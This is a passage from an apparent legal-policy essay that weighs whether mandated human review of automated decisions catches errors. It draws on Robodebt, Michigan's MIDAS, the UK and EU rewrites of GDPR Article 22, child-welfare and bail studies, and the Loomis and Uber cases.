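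Robodebt is the defenders' best example, but it doesn't prove that a reviewer would have caught the mistake. The averaging formula was unlawful, and a person who follows an unlawful formula calculates the same wrong debt as a computer. Centrelink staff had sometimes used averaging as a last resort before the online system existed, and they used it more in the scheme's first year, while much of the process was still manual. A reviewer instructed to approve averaged debts would probably have done so.

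The staff certainly slowed the process. At 20,000 cases a year, they would have needed about 39 years to process the 783,000 that the department planned for a single year. Crootof and colleagues call this the friction role, and here it would have limited the damage even if no employee had ever doubted the formula. Delay is a crude protection, since it slows the recovery of real overpayments just as much, but it gives journalists, lawyers and tribunals time to notice a bad rule before it affects several hundred thousand people.

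Throughout the scheme, recipients could still have a decision reviewed after it was made, by appealing to a tribunal. In 2017 one tribunal member, the law professor Terry Carney, ruled several times that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal these rulings. Individual review helped the people whose cases reached Carney, but it did very little for anyone else, because decisions at that level were not public and few other recipients could learn of them. The scheme continued for more than two years.

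Australia had no review mandate like Article 22 to repeal, and its social security law already allowed computer programs to make decisions. The episode therefore shows how one agency behaved when it was free to remove its staff from the process, a freedom that repeal would give to others.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's MIDAS made a similar mistake. It could spread a worker's earnings evenly over a calendar quarter and treat the result as a sign that the worker had lied about a particular week. The consequences were harsher than Robodebt's repayment demands because MIDAS found people guilty of fraud, for which Michigan charged a penalty of up to four times the disputed amount, plus interest.

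The state's unemployment agency later reviewed the fraud findings from October 2013 to late summer 2015. The often-quoted 93 percent error rate comes from its first check, which covered 22,427 automated findings. The fuller review covered 62,784 findings and produced a somewhat lower error rate for those the program made alone.

| How the agency reached the finding | Findings | Share that were wrong | Wrong findings, approximately |
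|---|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

If human involvement accounts for the entire gap, which is the reading most favorable to the defenders, involving an employee in all 40,195 automated findings would have prevented about 16,500 false accusations and left about 17,700 in place. The true effect could be much smaller, because the two groups of cases may not be comparable, and "some human involvement" covers anything from a proper investigation to a brief look at a screen.

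The second row supports the critics' case at least as much as the comparison supports the defenders'. A safeguard that lets through 9,900 false accusations of fraud has failed by any ordinary standard. It may also have misled people, since a worker who heard that an employee had handled the case would have had more reason to think the accusation sound. On this evidence, weak review was better than none but still far from good enough for the state to rely on.

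A check requiring much less work would have exposed the problem. If the agency had picked 100 automated findings at random and investigated them properly, it should have found about 85 of them wrong, give or take about seven. At an hour each, that is two and a half weeks' work for one employee. This supports Green, because examining a small sample of a system's outputs can reveal what a reviewer who sees one file at a time may never notice. But nothing made the agency do it, and MIDAS went on issuing automatic findings for nearly two years. Defenders of individual review object that the agency could have used this better safeguard with little effort but didn't.

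### Britain's replacement for Article 22

Since February 5, 2026, the United Kingdom has allowed organizations to automate many decisions that Article 22 of its version of the GDPR used to restrict. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025) replaced that article with four new ones, 22A to 22D. An organization that fully automates a significant decision generally no longer has to fit one of the old article's three exceptions. A lender can turn down an applicant, or an employer can reject a candidate, without involving a person in the decision or asking for consent to automate it.

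Two restrictions remain. The first protects sensitive data, such as information about health, ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation. If a decision rests even partly on such data, an organization may fully automate it only with the person's explicit consent, or where there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorized by law. A disability benefit claim would normally fall under this restriction, though a government department acting under a suitable statute could probably meet the second condition. The other restriction stops organizations from fully automating significant decisions when they use data under a new legal ground called "recognised legitimate interests," which covers purposes such as preventing crime and responding to emergencies.

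Where a machine does decide alone, Article 22C requires the organization to do four things. It must give the person information about the decision, let them make representations, let them obtain human intervention, and let them contest the result. Unlike the EU's list of safeguards, this one also covers decisions that a statute authorizes. (British law had already given people in that position a right to ask for reconsideration.)

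So the British reform did leave something in the reviewer's place. It kept review on request but removed most of the pressure to involve a person before the decision. How much people lose depends on how many of them object. If refused applicants asked for a human about as often as American patients appeal Medicare Advantage denials, roughly 11 or 12 in every 100 would get one. The rest would have only the machine's decision, whereas previously an employee might have looked at some of their files first, however briefly.

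Critics of false assurance have some reason to welcome the change, because a company now has less incentive to employ someone merely to sign whatever the program produces. It can dismiss the employee, admit that a machine decides, and offer the four safeguards, which is at least more honest. Article 22A's requirement of meaningful involvement also rules out the token signature.

The act does not define "meaningful," though anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. The Information Commissioner's Office, the regulator, gave more detail in guidance on AI written under the earlier law. Reviewers had to take an active part and not just apply the recommendation routinely. They needed the authority and competence to go against it, and had to weigh it against all the available information, including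 factors the program left out. A clerk with 96 seconds for each file would struggle to meet that standard.

Article 22D lets ministers make regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, that declare certain kinds of involvement meaningful or not meaningful. A careful minister could use this power to rule out bulk approval, but a less careful one could declare a quick glance to be enough. Any decision an official had glanced at would then fall outside Article 22C, and the applicant would lose the right under that article to a proper review.

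Parliament set other standards elsewhere in the same section of the act. For the intelligence services, a decision is not "entirely automated processing" if the process gives a human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. Nobody has to take the opportunity, so the clerk with three hundred files a day could meet this standard without reviewing any of them. The police rules are stricter. A police force may withhold the usual information and the right to contest if providing them would, for example, endanger an investigation, but it must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. A suspect who does not know about a decision cannot object to it, and Parliament evidently thought that someone should review it on the suspect's behalf.

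It is too early to tell whether British organizations have dismissed their reviewers, kept them, or assigned them to handle requests for a human. The new articles have applied for only ten months, and there seem to be no public figures. Figures may not appear soon, because Articles 22A to 22D do not oblige anyone to publish how many decisions they automate, how many people ask for a human, or how often the human changes the result. American insurers and the large online platforms have to report at least some of this. The government could have required the same to show that its reform had done no harm, and its failure to do so gives some support to the fear that cheaper decisions arrive before any means of checking them.

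### The rewriting of Article 22 in Brussels

The European Commission proposed a smaller change in November 2025, as part of the Digital Omnibus. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the Commission's wording alongside the Council's first revisions. The Commission would have kept the three exceptions but rewritten them as conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, and it would have loosened the test of contractual necessity, which EDRi opposes. The amendment would have replaced only the first two paragraphs of the article, leaving the right to obtain human intervention, in the third, unchanged.

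As in Britain, the proposal mainly threatened the human who decides beforehand. EDRi argues that it would make the necessity test circular, because the result would depend on how a company chose to design its product. A lender might offer loan decisions in 30 seconds, which no employee could deliver, and then claim that this service makes automation necessary. EDRi adds that a change this important needs a full legislative process, including an assessment of its effect on fundamental rights, and does not belong in a package that the Commission presents as simplification.

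The Commission's wording has some merit. A strict necessity test may be one reason companies add a person who does nothing, and a lender that could automate openly would at least owe its customers a right to contest its decisions. But that benefit depends on real human intervention, which the Commission did not propose to define.

The member states resisted, and their first compromise seemed to drop the change to Article 22. Agence Europe's *EU Council effectively kills proposed revision of GDPR* reported that the compromise removed all the substance of the Commission's plan for the regulation.

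That was a little premature. In April the Council's presidency circulated a second compromise, explained in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). The compromise kept Article 22 as a prohibition with limited exceptions, as several governments had demanded. But it also revised a recital, an explanatory paragraph that precedes the articles of an EU law. Under the revised recital, an organization relying on the contract exception does not have to show that only a machine could have made the decision. A later draft from the Council of the EU (2026) appears to keep this passage.

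Recitals are not binding, but courts use them to interpret the articles, and here they would need to interpret "necessary." The Council's drafts therefore adopted the structure EDRi wanted while giving the Commission much of the practical effect it sought. For someone applying for a loan or a phone contract, the recital probably matters more than whether the article begins with a prohibition or a permission.

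Neither matters much to someone claiming a benefit, because a welfare agency does not decide claims under a contract. It would use the exception for decisions that the law authorizes, which the Commission proposed to leave essentially unchanged. Opponents of the Digital Omnibus should therefore be careful about citing Robodebt and MIDAS as warnings. Those systems show what a government agency may do when it is free to automate, but European governments can already grant that freedom by passing a law with suitable safeguards.

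Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reports that the member states settled their position in October 2026, two weeks after their ambassadors had considered a text without adopting it. The European Parliament, where members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments, did not yet have a position. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, expects one in February 2027, citing the German news site netzpolitik.org. The two can begin negotiating only after that, and the contract test could still change in either direction.

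### When the human makes things worse

So far the comparison has been between weak review and no review in the same sort of agency and program. Orly Lobel, a law professor at the University of San Diego, thinks lawmakers neglect the comparison between machines and people. In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) complains that they judge machines by their failures in absolute terms and seldom ask how often people fail at the same task. She would compare the two on performance, the number of people each can serve, how well their decisions can be explained, how easily their mistakes can be traced, their prospects of improvement, and who is liable. Where the machine does better, she thinks the law should encourage automation, sometimes require it, and in certain circumstances prohibit human intervention.

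Lobel attributes the present preference for humans partly to bias. People favor whatever arrangement already exists, feel losses more than gains, distrust what seems artificial, and overrate their own abilities. She cites experiments in which patients gave up better care to have a human decide, and she suspects that laws requiring a human in high-stakes decisions encourage the public to distrust even good machines. This reverses premise 3 of the false-assurance critique, in which Green worries that a reviewer makes the public trust a bad machine. Lobel and Green could both be right about different systems.

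One of her examples is aviation. Aircraft may fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is in control, because it holds altitude more precisely than a pilot does. The rule shows that regulators will restrict human control when they have good evidence for doing so, but not that they will do without humans, since the pilots are still in the cockpit and can take over. Aviation authorities also test and certify the equipment first, and no one did that for MIDAS.

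Lobel's example of criminal records is better. Some American states let people with old convictions clear their records, but those who qualify often have to apply, and many never do. She endorses a proposal by the legal scholar Colleen Chien that the state should find the eligible records and clear them automatically. Requiring a human decision in each case would keep thousands of people from getting the clearance they are already legally entitled to.

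Clearing a record differs from raising a debt, however. Nearly everyone whose record the program clears is glad of it, and the mistake that hurts an individual is a failure to clear, which leaves them where they were and can still be open to review. When Robodebt went wrong, it took money from people who had done nothing wrong. A defender can accept automatic approvals and still want a person to look at refusals, debts and accusations. The British act makes a similar distinction for the police, whose rules cover only automated decisions with an adverse effect, but its general rules also cover favorable ones.

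Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, starts from Huq's rejection of a right to a human decision. In *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, he argues that people should be able to insist on the better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. If a machine is more accurate and less biased, a right to a human decision is a right to a worse one. He expects the public may eventually demand a right to machine decisions, at least for some purposes.

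Coglianese also points out that human-run agencies can keep people waiting for years. The same delay that would have limited Robodebt's damage harms people who need a payment. Suppose an office receives 400 good claims a day, and its only reviewer can sign 300. After 60 working days, 6,000 people are waiting, and a new claimant faces a wait of 20 working days. If the reviewer would have changed almost none of the results, the mandate has made people wait about a month for rent money with little benefit.

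He also cites eBay's automated system for settling disputes, and reports that customers who use it are more likely to return than customers who never had a dispute. But eBay has to keep its customers. Someone who is unhappy with the unemployment office can't take their claim to a competitor, so the agency loses nothing when its system treats people badly, unless a law or a court penalizes it.

Neither Lobel nor Coglianese would have approved of Robodebt or MIDAS. Lobel wants governments to automate with systems that have proved safer, fairer or more accurate than people. Coglianese wants careful design, validation, and repeated audits. Nobody had shown that either program was better than the staff it replaced, and each would have failed a modest test. Although the two programs are therefore not evidence against the kind of automation that Lobel and Coglianese recommend, they are evidence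 that a government under pressure to save money may automate without first showing that the system is better.

Lobel's case for keeping people out is convincing where the machine's error rate is very low. But Michigan did not know its system's error rate until its employees went back through the files. A legislature could accept her conclusion and still keep the review duty for each type of decision until the agency has published a test, on a random sample of real cases, that shows what the reviewers add. An agency clearing old convictions might pass within months, while one that wanted to accuse people of fraud would have to investigate those hundred files first.

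## Whether reviewers catch the machine's errors

To measure how often reviewers catch the machine's errors, researchers have to know which of its outputs were wrong, and usually nobody does. Michigan learned which of its decisions were wrong only by redoing the cases. When a judge jails someone whom an algorithm would have released, nobody can learn how that person would have behaved if released. Researchers have worked around this problem in several ways, and their results appear to disagree partly because their methods differ.

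### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

The defenders' best documented example of reviewers catching the machine's errors comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose child-welfare office Green noted as an exception. The county, which includes Pittsburgh, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect, and its workers decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016 the county began giving them a score from 1 to 20 for most reports. One statistical model used administrative records to predict whether the authorities would remove a child from home, and another predicted whether someone would report the child again. Workers saw the highest result for any child in the family. If a child's removal score was 18 or more, the tool displayed a flag, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the report without an investigation.

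The county later discovered that many scores were wrong. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), the main cause was that database queries mistakenly returned zeros, so a family with a long record could look like one with none. The county disclosed the fault, and the researchers could compare the score each worker saw with the score the tool should have shown.

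*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a later and fuller analysis by the same researchers, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, used 12,680 reports from the 19 months before the tool arrived and 10,946 from the 17 months after. The researchers left out reports that the county was legally required to investigate, since workers had no choice about those. By their count, more than half of the displayed scores were too low, about a quarter were too high, and fewer than a quarter were right. Most of the errors were small, and only a tenth of the scores were off by more than five points. But because of the fault, 1,958 of the 2,849 reports that should have carried a flag did not.

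Fogliato and colleagues first checked whether workers were using the tool. After it was introduced, the share of reports investigated rose from 65 to 77 percent among those that deserved a flag and fell from 61 to 49 percent among the rest, so workers had not ignored it.

Workers do not seem to have followed the screen blindly, since they investigated reports whose flag was missing at about the same rate as reports whose flag appeared. When the screen understated a family's risk, the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high as for comparable families with correct scores, after allowing for the month, the worker and the type of allegation. These investigations also seem to have been justified, because the county was considerably more likely to offer these families services or reopen an old case than it was for comparable families with correct scores.

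The workers did less well when the machine raised a false alarm. They investigated wrongly flagged families more often than similar families without a flag, and those investigations were less likely to lead to anything. This looks like automation bias, perhaps because workers had to go to a supervisor to close a flagged report. However, there were only 41 such reports, too few for a firm conclusion.

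This is good evidence that people can work with a faulty score without being led by it, but it doesn't show what share of wrong recommendations they catch. A wrong score doesn't always produce a wrong recommendation, since a family displayed at 12 instead of 14 might deserve the same response. The errors also weren't random. Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict from a family's characteristics how far its score would be off, and they think the families with understated scores may have been in more danger than other families with the same true score. Some of the workers' apparent skill could therefore be a response to alarming phone calls that would have led to an investigation whatever score was displayed.

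The workers also had advantages that many reviewers lack. They had the details of the call, which the score did not use, and they could look up the correct family records in another system. Many had also made these decisions for years without a score, and Fogliato and colleagues ask whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well. An official who sees only a program's output and has never done the work without it has much less to check it against.

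Although the workers often made the right decision despite a wrong score, they apparently did not recognize that the tool was broken. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the workers might have noticed the fault if the tool had displayed the facts behind each score, although they might also have trusted that display and stopped consulting the records. Even the defenders' best case partly supports Green because, as in Michigan, checking a sample of cases would probably have exposed a fault that good individual decisions did not.

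### The racial gap

After the tool arrived, the hotline workers investigated 62 percent of reports involving a Black child and 53 percent of the others, a gap of 9 percentage points. Fogliato and colleagues calculated that if the tool alone had selected the same number of reports, always choosing the highest scores, the rates would have been 66 and 51 percent, a gap of 15 points. Workers investigated 58 percent of reports involving children in poor neighborhoods and 57 percent of the others, while the tool alone would have selected 65 and 54 percent.

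Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, studied four years of decisions in the same county and reported a larger difference. They put the gap between Black and white children at 20 points for the tool alone and 9 points when workers decided. Workers they interviewed described weighing a family's whole situation and allowing for things they thought the tool got wrong.

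The gap was also 9 points before the tool arrived, when workers investigated 68 percent of reports about Black children and 59 percent of the rest. The workers kept the tool from widening the county's existing disparity, but they did not narrow it. Fogliato and colleagues also based their tool-only calculation on the scores that workers saw, faults included, so some of the 15 points may be due to the broken queries and not to the model's design. A smaller gap also does not prove that the decisions were more accurate, because that depends on how many children in each group were in danger, which neither analysis could observe directly.

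### Bail judges who override

The strongest evidence for premise 1, that reviewers cannot reliably tell the machine's wrong outputs from its right ones, comes from American bail hearings. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who decided 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or facing a new arrest, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode it in 18 percent of cases, detaining 12 percent of the defendants it recommended releasing and releasing 54 percent of those it recommended detaining.

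Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and 10 percent did better. Angelova and colleagues report the same split in the 2025 version, published in the *Review of Economic Studies*. Nearly 70 percent of the judges would have done better by flipping a coin to choose their overrides. On average, the overrides raised the rate of misconduct (missed court dates or new arrests) among people released by 2.4 percentage points.

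Since a detained defendant has no chance to miss court, the researchers had to estimate what would have happened if the algorithm had decided.

1. Take a judge who releases 80 percent of defendants. The algorithm could release the same share by choosing the 80 percent with the lowest scores. Holding the share fixed means that a lenient judge does not look unskilled merely for being lenient.
2. The judge's own misconduct rate is on record. The rate for the algorithm's 80 percent is not, because judges jailed some of those people.
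3. The court assigned cases to judges more or less by chance, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. Among the low-scoring 80 percent, one judge may have released 85 percent, another 92 and another 98.
4. Plot the misconduct rate among each judge's releases against the share that the judge released, and extend the line to 100 percent. This estimates how the whole group would have behaved if everyone in it had gone free.
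5. Compare the two rates. If the estimate for the algorithm is 14 percent and the judge's own rate is 17, the judge's overrides did harm.

The method depends on extending that line correctly, and Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they extended it in other ways. If cases had not been assigned to judges by chance, they could have concluded almost nothing, because the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0 to 98 percent, depending on what one assumes about the people in jail.

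It also assumes that the judges were trying only to prevent misconduct. In this city the law limited them to that aim, so a judge who released a defendant out of compassion was departing from the job as the law defined it. Defenders of human review who value mercy may not mind, but they can't count the release as a caught error.

The judges who beat the algorithm seem to have made better use of facts it did not have. They did not override it more often than the other judges, or for defendants whose records looked different. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and money, while the less successful judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. After hearing a case in which a defendant on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offense,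 they jailed more low-risk defendants, with no detectable fall in misconduct.

The estimates for individual judges were mostly too imprecise to identify the good reviewers, so it would be hard for a court to keep them and restrain the rest. Experience and political affiliation did not help to identify them either. The one notable difference was that the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

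The judges in this court generally made up their minds from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and usually lasted less than five minutes. They seldom asked the defendant anything. A defender of human review could fairly say that this was hardly a test of careful judgment, but a legislature that requires review in a busy office may well get review much like this.

### A trial with and without the score

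A randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, produced what looks like the opposite result. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 1,891 first arrests in which a judge decided whether to require cash bail or release the person on a signature alone. In a randomly chosen half of the cases, the judge saw a recommendation and the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used set of risk scores based on age and criminal history. The figures are interim, and as *Better Together?* points out, the trial evaluated only one judge.

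The judge did not defer to the score, according to a preprint by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024). The judge's decisions matched the tool's recommendation in 70 percent of cases when the judge had not seen it, and seeing it raised this only to about 76 percent. In 162 of the 232 cases where the judge saw the recommendation and departed from it, the judge released someone on a signature when the tool had recommended cash bail.

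Seeing the score did not make the judge's decisions measurably better or worse. The researchers could establish this without knowing how every defendant would have behaved. Suppose each half of the trial contains 1,000 people. Because the split was random, about the same number in each half would have stayed out of trouble if released on a signature. If the judge released 600 of these people in the half without the score and 620 in the half with it, then about 20 fewer people faced an unnecessary demand for bail because of the score, even though nobody knows the total who would have stayed out of trouble. The researchers could directly count the opposite mistake, a release followed by a new arrest.

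They then asked how the tool would have done alone. Where the judge released someone for whom the tool had recommended cash bail, they could see whether the person was later arrested. Where the judge demanded bail and the tool would not have, they could not know whether the person would have been arrested if released, so they calculated the best and worst results the tool could have had. Even in the best case, the tool would have demanded unnecessary bail more often than the judge did. The tool and the judge generally did not differ significantly in how often they released someone who was later arrested again.

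Whether the judge or the tool did better overall depends on how bad one mistake is relative to the other. Ben-Michael and colleagues find the judge clearly preferable if an unnecessary demand for bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new arrest. Below that ratio, the data are inconclusive. They tried ratios from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the tool was clearly better.

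The two bail studies are easier to reconcile than they appear, because they compared judges with algorithms in different ways. In the mid-Atlantic city, Angelova and colleagues set the algorithm to release the same share of defendants as each judge, so they were comparing how well judge and algorithm ranked people by risk. In Dane County, the tool used a cutoff set by officials, which was stricter than the judge's own. A stricter cutoff will usually result in bail for more people who don't need it, even if the tool ranks defendants just as well as the judge does. The Dane County judge may have been no better than the tool at identifying dangerous defendants, and simply more lenient.

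A defender can still count this in the judge's favor, because without a judge the recommendation, with its strict cutoff, would have taken effect. A critic can reply that changing the cutoff would cost the county much less than employing a judge.

### Child protection teams in Colorado

In the field experiment reported in *Better Together?*, human and machine together came closer to success. From November 2020 to March 2022, teams of about five social workers in a large Colorado county decided which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random set of families, they could consult a score that predicted removal from home. The trial covered 4,681 children. Children whose teams could consult the score went on to have 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A broader index of harm based on hospital records fell by a twentieth of a standard deviation, a modest effect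 that was barely statistically significant.

The teams achieved this by choosing different children to investigate, without investigating more families or investigating high-scoring children more often than before. Among families whose reports they closed, children came to less harm afterwards when the team had seen a score. Notes from the meetings suggest that, with the score, workers no longer had to search through old records and could concentrate on what had changed in the family. Nearly all the benefit was in complicated cases.

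The law did not allow a group in which the tool decided alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated how the tool would have done. They assumed it would have selected the 30 percent of children with the highest scores, the same share that teams investigated. They also assumed, in the tool's favor, that the children whom only the teams selected would have been no worse off without an investigation. Even so, under realistic assumptions about how much investigations help, teams with the score did slightly better than the tool would have alone, although the difference was too small to be statistically reliable.

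When teams without the score closed reports on children who would have scored 20, the highest possible, those children later suffered nearly 0.6 standard deviations more harm than average. When teams had seen the 20 and closed the report anyway, the difference was about 0.1. So teams seem to have overruled the highest scores mostly for children who were in less danger than their history suggested. A rule forcing teams to investigate every high score would have achieved little.

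Following the tool alone would also have meant investigating more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams did, with no sign that this would have protected them better. These results fit those from Allegheny. But Colorado's reviewers worked in groups, so the experiment does not show how one person given the same score would have done.

### Doctors, and the average of many experiments

The evidence from medicine is also mixed. Angelova and colleagues summarize a 2021 study by Abaluck and others of doctors who departed from the guidelines for treating atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. Most departures had no measurable justification in the patient's expected benefit, and many doctors did no better than chance. A guideline isn't a machine, but the doctor faces much the same choice as a reviewer, between a general rule and an impression of the individual case. But Finkelstein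 and others found in 2022 that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know more. Mere carelessness seems an unlikely explanation, since they have so much at stake.

A 2023 experiment by Agarwal and others tested radiologists with an actual AI system. Seeing its predictions did not make their decisions more accurate on average unless they also received background information about the patient.

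Pooled analyses are meant to average over such differences. Recent critics of human review rely on *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a review by Vaccaro and others. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro and Almaatouq followed it with an automated analysis that adds new experiments as they appear. As of October 2026, it confirms that combinations of humans and AI do significantly worse on average than whichever of the two does better alone. It also finds that they do significantly better than people working alone.

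The second finding matters to an agency considering giving its officials an algorithm, because the officials will probably improve. For a review mandate, the question is whether a machine with a reviewer does better than the machine alone, and neither average shows this. If the machine is more accurate than the person, the shortfall is the accuracy lost by adding the reviewer. If the person is more accurate, the two together can do worse than the person alone and still make fewer mistakes than the machine alone.

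### Where overrides help

Premise 1 is false as a general statement, because reviewers in Allegheny County and Colorado, and a tenth of the bail judges, could tell many misleading scores from sound ones. But most of the judges could not, and a legislature that mandates review cannot assume that its reviewers will be as good as the best tenth.

Some of the difference comes from what the reviewer knows. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, divides what a judge notices into recorded facts that the algorithm also uses, relevant facts that it lacks, and noise such as a defendant's manner or the judge's own tiredness. An override helps if the extra facts outweigh the noise. In every case, the hotline workers knew what the caller had just told them, an important fact that the algorithm lacked. A bail judge reading a report had fewer extra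 facts and plenty of noise.

The noise in judges' decisions can be surprisingly large. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study by Kleinberg and others in which judges released defendants with a 75 percent predicted risk of misconduct almost as often as those with a 48 percent risk. A program trained only to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges. It had learned their usual habits without their lapses, which suggests that inconsistency caused much of their error.

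It also matters whether the machine predicts the thing that the official has to decide. The settings compare as follows.

| Setting | What the machine predicted | What the person had to decide | What only the person knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny County hotline, 2016–17 | Removal from home, or another report | Whether to investigate this report | The details of the call |
| Colorado teams, 2020–22 | Removal from home | Whether to investigate this report | The current allegation, and which children an investigation might help |
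| Mid-Atlantic bail court, 2016–20 | Missed court dates and new arrests | Who would miss court or face a new arrest | Housing, details of the charge, notes by court staff |

In the first two settings, as in Douglas County, the machine's prediction covered only part of the question, so a worker who closed a high-scoring case did not necessarily contradict it. In the bail court, the law had reduced the judge's task to predicting the same outcome as the algorithm, so a judge could improve on the algorithm only by forecasting more accurately, which few people can do.

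*Better Together?* cites a similar condition from Vaccaro's 2024 review, that people add most where they are better than the machine at part of the task and know which part. The Colorado workers knew that the score left out the current allegation. Knowing how a machine works is evidently not enough, since the bail judges had been trained on the scoring system and saw every factor it used, yet most still misjudged what they could add.

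### How far the evidence reaches

The clearest harm in these studies came from the mid-Atlantic judges, most of whom made their decisions worse by overriding the algorithm. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find little sign in courts of the blind reliance that critics fear, and they cite a study by Stevenson and Doleac in which a risk score's influence on judges weakened over time. Rubber-stamping therefore seems less common than the false-assurance critique suggests, at least among judges, who are used to deciding for themselves and whose names are on the rulings.

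The bail findings may not hold for the benefits office. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that researchers have mostly found excessive trust in tasks that involve establishing a present fact, such as diagnosing an illness or monitoring a cockpit, and excessive distrust in forecasts of what somebody will do later. Deciding whether a lodger's wages count as household income is a task of the first kind. An official who checks such decisions is therefore more likely to resemble the radiologists who followed a wrong suggestion than the judges who overruled a right one, and we can't estimate from the bail studies how many errors that official would miss.

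The machines in these studies were also simple. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, most risk tools in use are old statistical formulas rather than products of machine learning. A 2021 review they cite gave six pretrial tools scores between 0.64 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The score is the chance that a tool assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen person who later commits misconduct than to a randomly chosen person who does not. Reviewers who can improve on these tools might add nothing to more accurate ones.

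Ben-Michael and colleagues tested a language model, Meta's Llama3, on the Dane County cases. Following its recommendations alone would have led to unnecessary bail substantially more often than the judge's decisions did. But they gave it only the facts that the Public Safety Assessment uses, and Llama3 dates from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about how a current model would do with the whole file. It also doesn't show whether a reviewer would catch the model's errors, because the judge never saw its recommendations. A person who receives a score of 16 has to work out the reasons for it, whereas a current model's recommendation can come with a page of fluent reasons. Several of the experiments that Green cites found that explanations make people trust wrong answers more. If that is true of these explanations, the independence of the Allegheny workers may be hard to reproduce.

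## Whether a review mandate shields institutions or exposes them

Even a reviewer who catches few errors could be worth having if the duty to provide one gives people a claim against the institution. According to premises 3 and 4 of the false-assurance critique, the mandate protects the institution instead, because it makes a flawed algorithm easier to accept and the reviewer takes the blame when the algorithm fails. In several relevant court cases, the outcome depended largely on whether the institution had to prove that the human reviewer had done something or only had to show that there was one.

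### A judge's discretion in Wisconsin

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending by comparing a defendant with a group of similar people. Loomis scored high on all three of its risk scales. The judge cited the scores among the reasons for ruling out probation and imposed sentences totaling 11 years, six of them in confinement.

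In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that using a risk score to sentence him violated due process because the company kept its formula secret, the scores described groups rather than him, and the tool took his sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments but set conditions. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. The scores may help them judge whether an offender can live safely under supervision, but may not settle that question. A judge who considers a score must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports containing the scores must carry written warnings, including that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.

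The sentencing judge later said that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without COMPAS. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this and concluded that the judge had given the scores little or no weight, although the judge had mentioned them when explaining the sentence to Loomis.

Green thinks the ruling contradicts itself. A score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to use one if it may only support a sentence the judge would have imposed anyway. He adds that the warnings give judges conflicting advice, since the court praised such tools for their accuracy but cautioned that they may be inaccurate and biased. The research he cites suggests that people change how they reason in response to an algorithm without noticing, so a judge can sincerely say that a score made no difference and be wrong. Green thinks the court should have examined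 whether the tool was good enough to show a judge at all.

The Loomis ruling is strong evidence for premise 3. The court had serious doubts about COMPAS, but the judge's discretion allowed it to approve COMPAS without resolving them. The tool's maker, equivant, then announced the result in *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* under a headline saying that the court "affirms the use of COMPAS in sentencing," though it also quoted the condition that judges use the tool properly.

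The case does not support premise 4, because nobody blamed the judge. A review mandate did not create the problem either, since sentencing judges had discretion long before COMPAS. The ruling did add a requirement that judges give independent reasons, and a defendant could appeal if a judge cited only the score. But a judge can meet that requirement by mentioning the seriousness of the crime and the defendant's record, which are available in almost every case.

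### Uber's risk team

Defenders of review mandates reply that a mandate imposes a duty, and that people can sue an institution that breaches it. Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola brought such suits in Amsterdam under the GDPR.

After closing four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, Uber denied that software had made the decisions. It said its program flagged suspicious activity, which specialist employees then investigated using internal protocols and their own experience. According to the Dutch law firm De Clercq, Uber said that two of these employees had to agree before it closed an account. In March 2021 the district court accepted this description as proof of meaningful human intervention and ruled against the drivers.

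If the case had ended there, it would have given the critics a strong example. Uber had protected itself by describing a procedure, and the drivers, who had no access to its Kraków offices, could hardly show that the employees had not followed it.

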